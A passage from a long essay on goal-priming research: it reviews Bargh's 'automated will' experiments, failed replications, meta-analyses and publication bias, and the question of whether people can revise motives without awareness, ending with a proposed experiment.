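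Bargh, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2001) looked for several of these signs in *The Automated Will*. In their first experiment, 78 people did a word-search puzzle. For half of them, the hidden words included "win", "compete", "succeed", "strive", "attain", "achieve" and "master". The other half looked for words like "ranch", "carpet" and "shampoo" instead. Everyone then had ten minutes to find as many words as possible in three new puzzles about foods, insects and colours. The paper reports four more experiments, one of them about cooperation instead of achievement:

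| | Task after the priming | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment 1 | Find words in new puzzles | Primed people found more, with a *d* of about 0.70 |
| Experiment 2 | Play a game about fishing from a limited stock | People primed with cooperation words put more fish back |
| Experiment 3 | Solve puzzles or judge another person, either at once or after five minutes | The delay more than doubled the effect on puzzles, while the effect on judgments faded |
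| Experiment 4 | Make words from letter tiles until a voice on an intercom said to stop | 57% of primed people carried on after the signal, against 22% of the others |
| Experiment 5 | Choose between resuming an interrupted word task and rating cartoons | 66% of primed people went back to the word task, against 32% of the others |

Experiment 3 is the cleverest of these. Over time, the words' effect on people's judgments faded, while the same words' effect on their puzzle performance grew. An idea fading from mind could explain only the first result. In Experiments 4 and 5, people persisted at tasks and resumed them after interruption, as expected.

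Still, conscious goals produce all these signs too, so it matters whether people knew they had the goal. A student who reads "win, compete, succeed" and thinks "I'd better do well at this" will also keep going after the signal and prefer the word task to the cartoons. Bargh's team questioned people afterwards and concluded that they hadn't noticed any influence, but the words were in plain view. Custers and Aarts grant that people who consciously read such words could have formed a conscious intention then.

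### Repeating the experiments

By 2013 other publications had cited the 2001 paper well over 1,100 times. In *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*, Harris, Coburn and colleagues (2013) repeated the earlier paper's first experiment and the five-minute delay from its third.

Bargh no longer had the original puzzles, so the team rebuilt them from the published description. They also took unusual care to keep the experimenter from knowing who got which words. Someone with no other role in the study folded each priming puzzle, taped it shut and numbered it. Participants drew one from a box, opened it alone, and rang a bell when they had finished.

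In the first experiment, with 98 people, the primed group found an average of 17.8 words and the neutral group 19.4. This difference was the opposite of what was predicted, with an estimated effect size of *d* = −0.24 after adjusting for gender. In the second, with 66 people, participants drew their family tree for five minutes between the priming and the test, as Bargh's participants had. The two groups averaged 19.28 and 19.29 words.

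Harris and colleagues calculate that their experiments had a 93% and an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.70. For a true effect of 0.20, both chances were below 20%. But both estimates were below zero, which makes the results more informative than those chances suggest. Their average, weighted toward the larger experiment, is a *d* of about −0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.46 to 0.15. The results therefore count against even an effect much smaller than the original one, though not against a very small one.

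Bargh's team may have got a different result by chance, or because they used a single priming puzzle for each condition, while Harris's team used five. If many words in the achievement puzzle happened to lie along one diagonal, and many in the test puzzles did too, people would have had useful practice that had nothing to do with achievement. Bargh, who reviewed the replication, suggested that the experimenter's presence in the room might matter. That is hard to rule out, but other researchers had been reporting priming effects over the internet, with no experimenter in the room.

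Harris's team did not repeat the experiments on persistence and resumption, which are important for the claim about goals. FORRT's public atlas of replications lists the work of Harris and colleagues as the only replication of the 2001 paper, *The automated will*.

Other goal-priming studies have also replicated poorly. Pashler, Rohrer and Harris (2013), in *Can the Goal of Honesty Be Primed?*, tried to repeat a finding that people answer questions about their drinking more frankly after a vocabulary exercise containing words about honesty. They found no such effect.

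Many Labs 5, published in 2020, repeated ten studies whose first replications had drawn objections about method. Two of the ten came from a 2008 paper by Dolores Albarracín and colleagues on goals to be active or inactive. In one of the original experiments, people read words about action or inaction, then either doodled or rested, and wrote down their thoughts about a text. Those primed with action wrote fewer thoughts if they had doodled than if they had rested, apparently because doodling had satisfied the goal. This is a good test of whether a cue activates a goal, because there is no reason doodling would switch off an activated idea. Katherine Corker and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,690 people at seven American colleges, using the original priming task and a revised one, and did not find the pattern with either.

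The other experiment compared how well people primed with action and people primed with inaction did on problems like those in a college entrance exam. Christopher Chartier and colleagues tested 580 people online and 884 at eight universities. They estimated a smaller effect than the original study did but a larger one than the first failed replication did, so this failure is less clear-cut.

### Who does the replicating

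Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, collected 70 close replications of 49 findings. Social priming covers more than goal priming, including, for example, the study in which words about old age supposedly made people walk slowly. The original studies had 63 participants on average. The replications had 434 on average, but a few very large ones raise that figure, and the median replication had 126.

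| | Replications with at least one original author | Replications by independent teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number | 18 | 52 |
| Significant in the original direction | 12 | 0 |
| Average *d* | 0.40 | 0.002 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.23 to 0.58 | −0.03 to 0.03 |

If none of these effects existed, about one of the 52 independent replications would still be expected to succeed by luck, so it is unsurprising that none did. The 12 successes among the other replications are much harder to explain as luck.

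Defenders of priming have suggested that the original researchers were unusually skilled at this kind of experiment. Mac Giolla and colleagues reply that more than 160 people worked on the independent replications, so that skill would have to be very rare. Defenders also argue that priming depends on culture and context, so a cue that works in New York in 1998 may not work in Utrecht in 2012. This could plausibly explain any single failure, but if context mattered that much, the independent results should have varied a good deal, with some cues working in some places and backfiring in others. They varied no more than chance would produce around a true effect of zero.

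The difference between the two groups of researchers need not involve dishonesty. Researchers who believe in an effect may stop collecting data when the results look favourable, or leave a failed replication unpublished because they assume they made a mistake in running it. The successful replications were also smaller, with a median of 60 participants against 132 for the unsuccessful ones. If the effects were real, larger studies should have detected them more often.

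### What a small study can find

Some of the disagreement comes from how little small experiments can show. Suppose that priming has a true *d* of 0.35, close to the average that the main meta-analyses report, and that a researcher tests 20 people in each group. Chance alone makes the measured *d* vary from one such study to the next with a standard deviation of

√(2 / 20) ≈ 0.32

For groups of this size, an observed effect must reach about 0.64 to be significant, which is 0.29 above the true value, or about 0.9 standard errors. If 100 researchers run this experiment on a real effect, roughly 19 will get a significant result. If only those 19 publish, the average published effect will be about 0.8, more than twice the true value.

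A second team reads the journals, expects a *d* of 0.8, and calculates that 26 people in each group will give it an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Because the true *d* is 0.35, its chance is a little under one in four, and it would need about 130 people in each group to reach 80%. If the team fails, sceptics may wrongly say that the effect doesn't exist. With 78 participants, the first experiment of 2001 would have had only about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of this size.

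*The nonconscious cessation of affiliative motivation*, itself a study of goal priming, also concludes from the small average effect that earlier experiments probably overestimated the effects, if these are real at all, and that they will be hard to replicate without many participants.

Low power can explain individual failed replications, but not all the failures that Mac Giolla's team collected. A replication with 132 people has about an even chance of detecting a *d* of 0.35, and more than twenty of the 52 independent replications had at least that many participants. If the true effects were that size, the chance that twenty such studies would all fail is about one in a million. Perhaps some of the effects were real and others weren't, but the independent results don't show which.

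The original studies' average *d* of 0.72 is very weak evidence of an effect, because selective publication could produce a similar average without one. If journals publish only significant results, the published average for studies with 63 participants will be about 0.66 when the true value is 0.35, and about 0.60 when it is zero.

### The meta-analyses

Two large meta-analyses nevertheless supported priming. *From Primed Concepts to Action* (Weingarten, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found an average *d* of about 0.35 for words connected with a behaviour or goal. *Priming Behavior* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) pooled 862 effects from 351 studies and found an average *d* of 0.37. It included pictures as well as words, and also primes that don't point to any particular behaviour, such as money, God or a national flag. It concluded that priming is real and robust.

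The two figures are not fully independent, because Dai's team expanded Weingarten's database. Albarracín co-wrote both papers and the 2008 study that Many Labs 5 repeated.

Dai and colleagues did look for publication bias, and found some. Published effects averaged 0.39 and unpublished ones 0.26. They then estimated what the average would be without the bias. The answer depends heavily on what one assumes about the missing studies:

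| Method or assumption | Average *d* |
| --- | --- |
| No correction | 0.37 |
| Trend across studies, extended to a perfectly precise study (curved line) | 0.29 |
| Journals strongly favour significant results in either direction | 0.27 |
| Trend across studies, extended to a perfectly precise study (straight line) | 0.15 |
| Significant results in either direction are 10,000 times as likely to appear | 0.14 |
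| Journals strongly favour significant results in the predicted direction only | 0.03 |

Dai and colleagues prefer the assumption that journals favour significant results in either direction, because their collection includes negative effects as well as positive ones. That is reasonable, but the collection would include some negative effects under the less favourable assumption too, as long as journals sometimes published failures. A researcher who expects achievement words to improve performance, and finds that they significantly reduce it, may well have more trouble publishing that result than the one she hoped for. The method behind the figures of 0.27 and 0.03 also treats effects from the same study as independent, which they aren't. A different method that accounts for this dependence left a significant effect even under severe bias in the predicted direction. So the corrections leave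 the size of the effect very uncertain, but they don't show that it is zero.

In Replication Index's *Priming* (2026), the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack disputes the meta-analysis's conclusion. He argues that averaging studies can't correct their flaws, and much of his case uses figures from the meta-analysis, given here as he reports them. Visible primes produced 84% of the effects, and only 38% of the effects came from studies that used a funnelled debriefing to check what participants had noticed. Only three of the 224 reports mentioned preregistration, in which researchers commit to a method and analysis before collecting data.

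The 13 effects from preregistered studies averaged 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.24. Dai and colleagues say that this is too few effects to decide anything, and that people who run replications can also bias their results, for example by making choices that favour a failure. The interval includes a small positive effect but excludes 0.37, and the result agrees with what Mac Giolla's team found in a larger set of replications. Schimmack has a point when he complains that positive results without preregistration count as evidence while preregistered failures count as inconclusive.

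He is less convincing about some other warning signs. He mentions that many studies excluded participants or adjusted for extra variables, which can be ways of trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. Dai and colleagues found that neither practice was associated with significantly larger effects, though they acknowledge that researchers don't always report what they tried.

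Schimmack also complains that the meta-analysis gives no prediction interval, meaning the range in which the true effect of a new study would probably fall. It is possible to work one out roughly from the reported variation. The true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.40, so the interval is

0.37 ± 1.96 × 0.40, or about −0.4 to 1.2

On these figures, nearly one priming procedure in five would have the opposite of its intended effect. Some procedures may still work very well, but a researcher planning a new study cannot identify them from the average.

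Large independent replications seem the better guide, because they don't depend on guesses about missing studies. But they cover only 49 findings, and researchers may have picked findings that already looked doubtful. So some visible cues may still have a small effect on behaviour, though the striking effects in the best-known papers are much less likely to be real.

### Photographs in the call centre

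The experiments closest to the employee's situation took place at work. In 2009 Amanda Shantz and Gary Latham gave fundraisers in a university call centre their instructions on a sheet of paper. Some of the sheets had a photograph of a woman winning a race, and the fundraisers who received those sheets raised more money. Latham and Ronald Piccolo later found that a photograph of people working in a call centre had a stronger effect than the one of the race.

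Chen, Latham and colleagues (2021) pooled 34 effects of achievement primes, all of them visible, on behaviour in organisations and reported an average *d* of 0.44. According to Dai and colleagues, Chen's team did not assess publication bias. Shanks and Vadillo (2021) argued in *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming* that the workplace evidence suffers from both problems.

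Field experiments have one advantage over puzzles, since people raise money anyway and the result matters to someone. But it would be surprising if a photograph had a larger effect in a busy call centre, where so much else affects performance, than in a quiet laboratory. In Dai's much larger collection, primes about achievement, intelligence or efficacy had an average effect of 0.30, the lowest for any kind of content. An independent team could settle the matter fairly easily by preregistering a trial with several hundred callers.

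Even if the photographs do improve performance, that isn't clear evidence of an unconscious goal. The fundraisers knew that their job was to raise money, so they had the goal before they saw any picture. A photograph of people making calls might remind them of it, or make them think that management wanted them to work hard. This would also explain why the call-centre picture improved performance more than the picture of the race. An employee who works harder after such a reminder may be unaware that the picture affected her, but she still knows what she is trying to do.

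### Ideas or goals

Dai and colleagues found no significant difference between primes that point to a behaviour, such as the word "achieve", and primes that don't, such as a picture of a banknote. The average effect was 0.34 for the first kind and 0.39 for the second. If cues worked by activating goals, one would expect the first kind to have more effect. A banknote might still activate a goal indirectly, such as getting rich, but Dai's team took the result to mean that simple association explains most of the effect.

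The evidence for goals comes mainly from studies that varied how much people valued the outcome. Weingarten's team found an average *d* of 0.33 when the value was not manipulated and −0.06 when it was low. This fits Custers and Aarts's mechanism well, since a cue should produce no extra effort if the outcome has no good feelings attached to it. Single studies provide similar evidence. In one, advertising a brand of iced tea made people drink more of it only if they were thirsty.

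The larger meta-analysis offers less support than its summary might suggest. Raising the value of a goal added almost nothing, with an average *d* of 0.40 against 0.38. Lowering it reversed the effect of words that pointed to a behaviour, to −0.45, so people who did not care about achievement did worse after reading about it. But only 8 of the 862 effects came from conditions with a lowered value, and the mechanism does not predict a reversal. Without a reward signal, people should be indifferent to the goal, with no obvious reason to work against it.

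Dai and colleagues suggest that a disincentive leads people to control a response that the prime has set off. If people do this deliberately, the finding is evidence of conscious control, and the response need not have involved a goal. Some of the studies also selected people who already had little interest in achievement, and such people may differ from others in many ways.

If primes activate goals, their effects should also depend on how likely people are to succeed and whether they have had a chance to satisfy the goal before the test. Neither factor made a clear difference for either kind of prime, although only 30 effects came from studies that offered such a chance. Together with the failure of the doodling experiment in Many Labs 5, these results make the evidence that cues activate goals considerably weaker than the evidence that they sometimes affect behaviour.

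### Unaware of what?

Some evidence from Dai and colleagues seems to favour influence without awareness. The 136 effects of subliminal primes averaged 0.41, slightly more than the 0.36 for visible primes. Studies with a funnelled debriefing found effects as large as those without. If participants had just been guessing what the experimenter wanted, the effect should have been smaller when they could not see the words, or when researchers removed those who had worked out the study's purpose.

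This would be more persuasive if the effects were more trustworthy. Publication bias can inflate results for subliminal primes as easily as for visible ones, and weak tests of visibility let in people who partly saw the words. It is also odd that words nobody can see should affect behaviour as much as words people have spent several minutes looking for. Harris and colleagues cite a reanalysis of one set of data on priming between related words, such as "doctor" and "nurse", which put the effect at a *d* of only 0.06, even though that effect is well established and involves a much shorter route from cue to response than goal priming does. They also mention a study in which even quite obvious differences were modest. For example, people who like eggs eat egg salad more often than other people do, but the *d* was below 0.5. The original effect of finding "win" and "succeed" in a puzzle was larger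 than both, at 0.70.

Even if the subliminal effects are real, they would show only that people were unaware of the trigger, not that they were unaware of the goal. A thirsty person who drinks more after a subliminal prime about drinking presumably knows she is thirsty and wants a drink. The teenagers who wanted party tickets probably knew they liked parties.

Custers and Aarts point out that in most subliminal studies, researchers asked participants afterwards how motivated they had been. People who worked harder tended to report more motivation, but the primes did not affect these reports. Custers and Aarts conclude that the primes did not work by making people conscious of a motivation. They add that people may infer their motivation from how hard they have just worked.

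The most relevant evidence for an unconscious goal is the failure to find a difference in reported motivation between the groups. But with 30 people in each group, a study would miss a true difference of 0.35 standard deviations about three times in four. Also, if people judge their motivation by how hard they worked, and the primes made them work harder, then the primes should have raised their reports at least slightly. Either the studies were too small to detect this, or people base their reports on something else. Either way, the lack of a difference is weak evidence of what participants were aware of while they worked.

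Asking people during the task would be more informative. An experimenter could interrupt them once, at an unpredictable moment, and ask what they were trying to do. If primed people worked harder than unprimed people but were no more likely to say they were trying to do well, that would be a reason to think the goal was active without their knowing it. The experiment would need several hundred participants. It would also need a procedure for priming goals that works reliably in independent laboratories, and nobody has yet found one.

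So the experiments support only the weakest claim, that cues sometimes affect behaviour, and they support it mainly for cues people can see. The prize-winner's photograph may make the employee slightly more likely to stay late, but these experiments give no good reason to think it could give her a goal she was unable to notice.

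## Changing, dropping and weighing goals without awareness

Suppose the photograph beside the lift did give the employee a goal without her noticing. Reflective agency depends less on how a goal starts than on what can happen to it afterwards. She might find new ways to pursue the goal, it might conflict with something else she wants, or she might lose interest in it, all without knowing she had it. Psychologists have reported evidence of all three, and their experiments come closer than any others to showing that people can revise a motive unconsciously.

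Most of these studies use goal priming, which has a poor replication record. Mac Giolla and colleagues collected close replications of social priming studies, and 94% of them found a smaller effect than the original study. A single small positive result is therefore weaker evidence here than it would be in a field with a better record.

### Adjusting to new rules

Hassin, Bargh and Zimerman (2009), in *Automatic and flexible*, tested whether an unnoticed goal can help people adapt when a situation changes or only triggers practised routines. They primed people with achievement and gave them two tasks that call for flexibility. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people sort cards by colour, shape or number of symbols. They aren't told which rule to use, only whether each card was right or wrong. After a run of correct answers the rule changes without warning, and the researcher counts how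 often they keep sorting by the old one. In the other task, a version of the Iowa Gambling Task, people draw cards from several decks and have to discover that the decks with the biggest wins lose money in the long run. Hassin's team reported that primed people adapted better in both tasks.

This is the second capacity, adjusting the means. But even if the result is right, almost all of the adjusting may have been conscious. The person sorting cards hears that her last answer was wrong and knows that she is supposed to find the rule. The prime may have made her try harder at a task she already understood.

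Eitam, Hassin and Schul (2008), in *Nonconscious Goal Pursuit in Novel Environments*, chose tasks in which people learn without being able to say what they have learned. In the first experiment, as the Association for Psychological Science describes it, participants did a word search with achievement words or neutral ones, as in Bargh's experiments, and then ran a simulated sugar factory. In the usual version of this task, the player tries to hold output at a target by choosing how many workers to employ each month, and a hidden rule determines what happens:

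output = 2 × workers − last month's output + a random −1, 0 or 1

Workers are counted in hundreds and output in thousands of tons. Suppose the target is 9 and the factory made 6 last month. If a player hires 900 workers and keeps that number, output will alternate between 12 and 6, apart from random variation. To get close to 9, she should hire 700 or 800, then choose again based on the new output. Many players improve at this without being able to state the rule.

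Eitam's team found that achievement words helped people learn to run the factory and, in a second experiment, helped with a very different learning task. According to Replication Index's *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 107)* (2018), the factory experiment had only 51 participants, so a significant result was likely to overstate any real effect. A project that repeated about a hundred psychology experiments, and published its results in 2015, included the Eitam paper. That replication found a non-significant effect in the opposite direction, and FORRT lists no other replication.

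If the finding had held up, it would have been good evidence that people can learn new means to a goal without knowing how they do it. The players were unaware of the rule and perhaps of the puzzle's influence, but they were fully conscious of their goal of hitting the target, which the experimenter had given them.

The philosophical paper *Unconscious Motives and Actions* suggests several ways in which achievement words could improve performance without an unconscious goal. They might put someone in an energetic mood, so that only effective strategies come to mind and she picks the first one. Or they might make her want to do well, so that she sets herself a conscious goal. Consistent with this, Seitchik and Harkins (2014) found that a prime's effect depended on how the experimenter defined the task and how participants consciously responded to the instructions. If the conscious task shapes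 the prime's effect in this way, an experiment like the card-sorting one can't show what an unnoticed goal would do by itself.

### Goals in conflict

The employee might take a long time to answer an old friend's dinner invitation without feeling torn about it. Kleiman and Hassin (2011), in *Non-conscious goal conflicts*, looked for such conflicts in six experiments. They used a dissociation, in which behaviour or the body shows signs of something that people do not report. The behavioural signs were slower decisions, more variable decisions and greater sensitivity to information in the surroundings. In one experiment they also measured participants' skin conductance, which rises with arousal. They concluded that goals can conflict without the person knowing.

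Each sign has other explanations. A puzzling cue might slow people down by making them unsure what to do, and skin conductance rises with almost any kind of excitement. All four signs together are harder to explain this way. The weak point is the lack of reported conflict, because a person can know about both of her goals without describing herself as in conflict. The employee knows that she likes her friend and that she has a report to finish, but she may not have noticed yet that the two conflict.

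These experiments also concern only part of the third capacity, settling conflicts. A slow answer is a sign that two goals are competing, but we can't tell from it whether the one that matters more to her will win. In a follow-up, *When Conflicts Are Good*, Kleiman and Hassin (2013) reported that nonconscious conflicts reduce confirmatory thinking, the habit of looking for evidence that fits what one already believes. This might help an employee in this state to doubt that the project really needs her, but the doubting would be ordinary conscious thought.

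In 2003, Ayelet Fishbach, Ronald Friedman and Arie Kruglanski looked more directly at how people settle conflicts between goals. They proposed that a temptation calls to mind the more important goal it threatens. For a student who wants good marks but likes television, seeing the word "television" should make the word "study" easier to recognise, and they found effects of this kind. Words for goals did not bring temptations to mind in the same way. In one experiment, women who were watching their weight waited in a room with either pictures of rich desserts or magazines unrelated to food, and could then take an apple or a chocolate bar. Those who had waited with the dessert pictures were more likely to take the apple.

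Other researchers have found nearly the reverse. In-Mind's *Successful Dieting in Tempting Environments* describes Wolfgang Stroebe's goal conflict model, in which the smell of pizza activates a dieter's goal of enjoying food and inhibits her goal of losing weight. The pizza then looks better to her, and even bigger. The two findings may apply to different people, because Fishbach's team found the protective link mainly in people who were good at resisting temptation. They thought this link forms when someone repeatedly faces the same temptation, remembers her goal and resists.

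On that explanation, successful dieters have something like a trained alarm. It helps settle a conflict in favour of the goal they care about more, so it belongs to the third capacity, and it may well be effortless. But a dieter knows that she is on a diet, and the alarm brings that goal to mind. The alarm also doesn't test whether the diet is a good idea, and it could work very well in someone with an eating disorder.

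### Attaching bad feelings to a goal

The fourth capacity is dropping or devaluing a goal. In *Goal priming and the affective-motivational route to nonconscious goal pursuit*, Aarts, Custers and Veltkamp extend the reward-signal account to bad feelings, which should make people stop pursuing a goal. Aarts, Custers and Rob Holland tested this in 2007 with 75 undergraduates. Much as in the experiment with teenagers, they used flashed words about socialising and a mouse task with a lottery for party tickets. The flashed words again made people faster, unless the team had paired them with negative words.

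*The nonconscious cessation of affiliative motivation*, which Aarts co-wrote, repeated this with 191 students in Germany. Each socialising word appeared for 23 milliseconds between two rows of Xs. A visible word followed for 150 milliseconds, negative for half the students and neutral for the other half. To keep the students looking, the experimenters asked them to press a key whenever a dot appeared. The students then clicked on 35 squares that appeared around the screen. The neutral group took 26.0 seconds on average and the negative group took 26.8, a difference that was in the predicted direction but not significant (*d* = 0.22, *p* = 0.14).

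The 95% confidence interval for that effect runs from about −0.06 to 0.5. If the true *d* is 0.22, the replication had only about a one in three chance of a significant result. Raising that chance to 80% would require about 325 people in each group.

The replication did find a clearer effect in students who had said at least a day earlier that company mattered a lot to them. The estimated effect was 0.56 for a student one standard deviation above the average on this measure and 0.10 for one equally far below it. The researchers had expected this, and none of the four other motives they measured made a difference. Still, the finding rests on a single interaction with a *p* of 0.027.

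The replication's design makes it hard to conclude that students stopped pursuing a goal. Every group saw socialising words, so the slower students may have lost the goal, never acquired it, or just become a little sluggish after reading unpleasant words. The researchers left out a group that saw no socialising words partly because, they say, such a group had performed much like the neutral group in the original study. That is hard to reconcile with their statement that the socialising words had made people faster.

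The mechanism is also open to doubt, because it requires bad feelings to pass from a visible word to one that people have not noticed. When pairing two things changes how much people like one of them, psychologists call the change evaluative conditioning. Experimenters have mostly failed to produce it when they kept people from noticing the pairings, for example by showing pictures very briefly.

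Students said they recognised 25% of the flashed words and 28% of new words, so they probably had not consciously seen the flashed ones. But they knew about the party and could have noticed whether they wanted to go.

Sitzmann and Bell (2017), in *The Dynamic Effects of Subconscious Goal Pursuit on Resource Allocation, Task Performance*, report a different way of getting people to drop a goal. People primed with achievement spent more time learning a skill, whereas those primed with underachievement tended to give up. A difficult conscious goal prevented this if people adopted it before their performance had slipped. Sitzmann and Bell trace the giving up to poor performance, which suggests that people may have consciously decided to stop because they saw they were doing badly, even if they had no idea why.

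### The selfish goal

Huang and Bargh (2014), in *The Selfish Goal*, built a general theory from findings like these. They propose that an active goal directs a person's attention, judgement and behaviour towards completing that goal, whether or not this is good for her overall. The name borrows the metaphor of Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, as neither genes nor goals literally want anything. Huang and Bargh think that conscious goal pursuit evolved from unconscious pursuit and kept its structure.

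One of their principles is that the strongest active goal "reconfigures" the person's thinking. Gráinne Fitzsimons and James Shah, for instance, found that people with an active goal felt closer to friends who were useful for it. If this is right, while the employee's wish for admiration is active, she will warm to the colleagues who notice her late hours and find her old friend's invitation slightly annoying. Another principle is that people will behave inconsistently over time as one goal gives way to another. Once the manager has praised her, she might leave at five for a week and wonder why she had been staying late.

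If Huang and Bargh are right, people can do a great deal without awareness, but this does not include judging their motives. On their model, a person pursues a goal until she reaches it or another goal becomes stronger, and nothing in the process compares the goal with her overall interests. Reconfiguration would make such a comparison harder, because the goal would already have biased the feelings and judgments that an unconscious process might use to assess it.

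The journal printed their article with replies. George Ainslie, a psychiatrist who studies self-control, argued that selfish goals must compete for the common currency of reward. If they do, a goal that keeps turning out badly should weaken, and the person's wider interests should have more influence than the metaphor suggests. Vaughn Becker and Douglas Kenrick replied that such goals serve more fundamental social and biological ones. Both replies soften the claim that goals ignore the person's interests, but neither adds a step at which she assesses a motive. Ainslie's competition determines only which goal brings the most reward.

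The theory can also explain too much. Someone who is generous on Monday and mean on Tuesday can be described as switching between two goals, and someone who is generous on both days as keeping one. To test the theory, a researcher would have to say in advance which goal was active and when it would switch off. The main method for this is priming, which is unreliable. Seitchik and Harkins's results also count against goals that operate independently of what the person consciously thinks she is doing.

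### Losing interest and passing judgment

Even if better experiments eventually show that people can lose interest in a goal without noticing the goal or the change, it would still be unclear whether they had judged the goal.

Someone who thinks people can exercise agency when their goals change without their awareness might point to the role of feelings. A person who has had ten miserable evenings at parties stops looking forward to them. Her desire to go has weakened in response to how parties made her feel, and it would not have weakened if they had been fun. The change therefore tracked what the goal was worth to her. Conscious judgment depends on feelings as well. When the employee decided that admiration was a poor reason to stay late, she may have relied on a twinge of embarrassment at the thought of showing off.

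Cues also appear to affect people differently depending on what they already care about. In *The Effects of Chronic Achievement Motivation and Achievement Primes*, Hart and Albarracín measured people's standing motivation to achieve, then showed them achievement words. In four studies, the words activated a goal to achieve in people with strong achievement motivation, but a goal to have fun in people with weak achievement motivation. So a person's response to a cue may reflect something lasting about them.

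Counteractive self-control theory supplies a better example, because it concerns a desire that weakens for the sake of a more important goal. The theory holds that people play down a temptation when it is within reach and giving in would interfere with such a goal (Medical Xpress, 2009). Kristian Myrseth, Fishbach and Yaacov Trope tested this by offering people leaving a gym a choice between health bars and chocolate bars. People who had not yet chosen rated the chocolate as less appealing than the health bars, while those who had already chosen rated the two about equally.

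The gym-goers' desire for chocolate seems to have weakened only while it was a threat. This resembles a judgment that chocolate isn't worth it, but chocolate is just as unhealthy after the choice as before, so they would have had no reason to abandon such a judgment once they had chosen. The change shows good self-control, but it fails the test that separated the employee from her tired colleague, whose wish to go home lasted only as long as his exhaustion.

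The 2007 experiment is also a poor example of tracking worth because the experimenters decided which words followed "party", so the pairings contained no information about whether parties were good for anyone. If the effect is real, the students lost interest because of arbitrary word pairings on a screen. In the replication, the effect was largest in the students who cared most about company, who had the least reason to give up a party. One would expect this if only people with a strong desire can lose much of it, but it would be a perverse result if the students were assessing whether parties were worth pursuing.

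Experimenters can mislead conscious judgment too. Students who believed a lie about the party would judge it badly, but they would still be judging, so the arbitrary pairings do not prove that the process is incapable of judgment. A more serious objection is that the process can represent too little. On Aarts and his colleagues' account, an outcome comes with a good or bad feeling, strong or weak. Such a feeling can register that parties have been unpleasant, but not that they were delightful and the wish to be seen at them is nevertheless shallow. For that, something has to represent the wish as one the person has and compare it with her view of how to live.

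This matters because people most need to assess motives that feel good. A process that relied on the record of good and bad feelings could have led the employee to drop her goal only if the praise had stopped, and a third manager who admired long hours could then have led her to take it up again. Her actual judgment should survive such a manager, although sticking to it might take some willpower.

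A defender of unconscious judgment might reply that other feelings could have been responsible. Perhaps each late evening brought a trace of shame as well as pleasure, and the shame built up until it outweighed the pleasure. *Nonconscious goal pursuit* (Oettingen, Grant and colleagues, 2006) reports a relevant comparison between people who had pursued a goal set off without their noticing and people who had pursued the same goal consciously. The first group felt worse afterwards than the second when the behaviour broke a social norm, but the groups felt the same when it conformed to one.

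So people can feel uneasy about what a hidden motive has made them do. Oettingen and colleagues argue that the first group felt worse because they had no explanation for their behaviour. The comparison suggests that their unease did not come from an unconscious verdict on the goal, since both groups had broken the norm in pursuit of the same goal and such a verdict should have troubled them equally. The unease could well lead someone to ask what she was up to, and so to find the motive, but at that point she would have access to it.

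So the case against unconscious judgment is stronger in these experiments. Even psychologists who attribute a great deal to unconscious processes leave some of this work to consciousness. Papies and Aarts say that awareness of their goals lets people start a completely new course of action, contemplate abstract goals, and monitor those goals over long periods. They list these as ways awareness helps, without claiming to prove that nothing else could do the same.

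### An experiment that could show unconscious judgment

A convincing experiment should start with a real motive that people don't know they have, because a goal that someone has just primed may be too weak to be worth judging. The wish for admiration would do. A researcher could measure it by setting people problems in two kinds of session, one in which colleagues will see the results and one in which nobody will:

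audience effect = problems solved when colleagues will see − problems solved when nobody will

Someone who solves 30 problems in the first kind of session and 24 in the second has an audience effect of 6. Many such people would probably say they were working hard because the problems were interesting.

Participants would first say, in what looks like a separate study, how much they care about various things, including getting better at their work. Some weeks later, they would read one of two versions of a story about a vain violinist who plays for applause. In one, his love of applause stops him improving because he sticks to easy crowd-pleasers. In the other, it makes him improve because he practises difficult pieces to show off. He is equally unpleasant in both versions, and neither mentions the reader. The researcher would then measure the audience effect again, and once more a month later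 with a different kind of work.

The two versions help separate a judgment from processes that could imitate it:

| What the story does to the reader | Version where applause stops him improving | Version where applause helps him improve | A month later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dislike of the violinist rubs off on her own wish for admiration | Audience effect falls | Falls just as much | Could go either way |
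| The story reminds her that she wants to improve, so she also works hard when nobody will see | Falls if she cares about improving | Falls just as much | Back to normal |
| She assesses her wish for admiration against her values | Falls if she cares about improving | Does not fall | Still lower, in the new work too |

The researcher also has to show that readers did not recognise themselves in the violinist. Asking them would put the idea in their heads, so she could question only a random group of participants. She would ask each of them once, at an unpredictable moment during the second set of problems, what they were trying to do and why. Later they would predict their own audience effect, as Hahn and Gawronski had people predict their implicit attitudes. She could use their answers to estimate how many of the other participants knew about the motive.

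This avoids picking out individuals as "unaware" on the basis of a noisy test. Suppose that 10% of the questioned group recognise their motive, and that the average audience effect among the others drops from 6 problems to 4. If people who recognise the motive have the same audience effect as everyone else, and lose it completely, they can account for a drop of only 0.6. The other 1.4 must have come from people who did not recognise it. (Some people will keep quiet about an embarrassing motive, so the researcher should check that the conclusion would survive if the true figure were 20% or 30%.)

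The experiment would have to be large. Suppose the first version lowers the audience effect by 0.3 standard deviations more than the second among people who care about improving, and that the versions do not differ among people who don't care. The researcher would need about 350 people in each of the four combinations of story and values, or 1,400 not counting those she questions, to have an 80% chance of detecting this.

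There is some reason to expect a null result. In 2012, researchers reported that people could do arithmetic by following instructions they could not see. Tal and Mudrik (2024) tried to replicate this in two experiments with high statistical power and did not find the effect. They conclude that consciousness may be necessary for integrating different kinds of information in a complex and flexible way. Applying a lesson about a violinist to one's own motive, in light of one's own values, seems to require that kind of integration. But the reader sees the story clearly, and her wish for admiration may be strong and long-standing, so she would have a much better chance of success than someone shown a word for a few hundredths of a second.

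A null result would be more informative if the experiment included one more group. Before these people read the story, the researcher would tell them how much harder they work when colleagues will see the results. If their audience effect then fell in the pattern that assessment predicts, while the effect stayed the same in people who had been told nothing, this would show that the story could change a motive and that the uninformed people lacked access to theirs. The causal version of the access requirement predicts this result. If the effect changed in the same way in both groups, that would be strong evidence against the causal version.

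## Control and self-monitoring with stimuli people do not see

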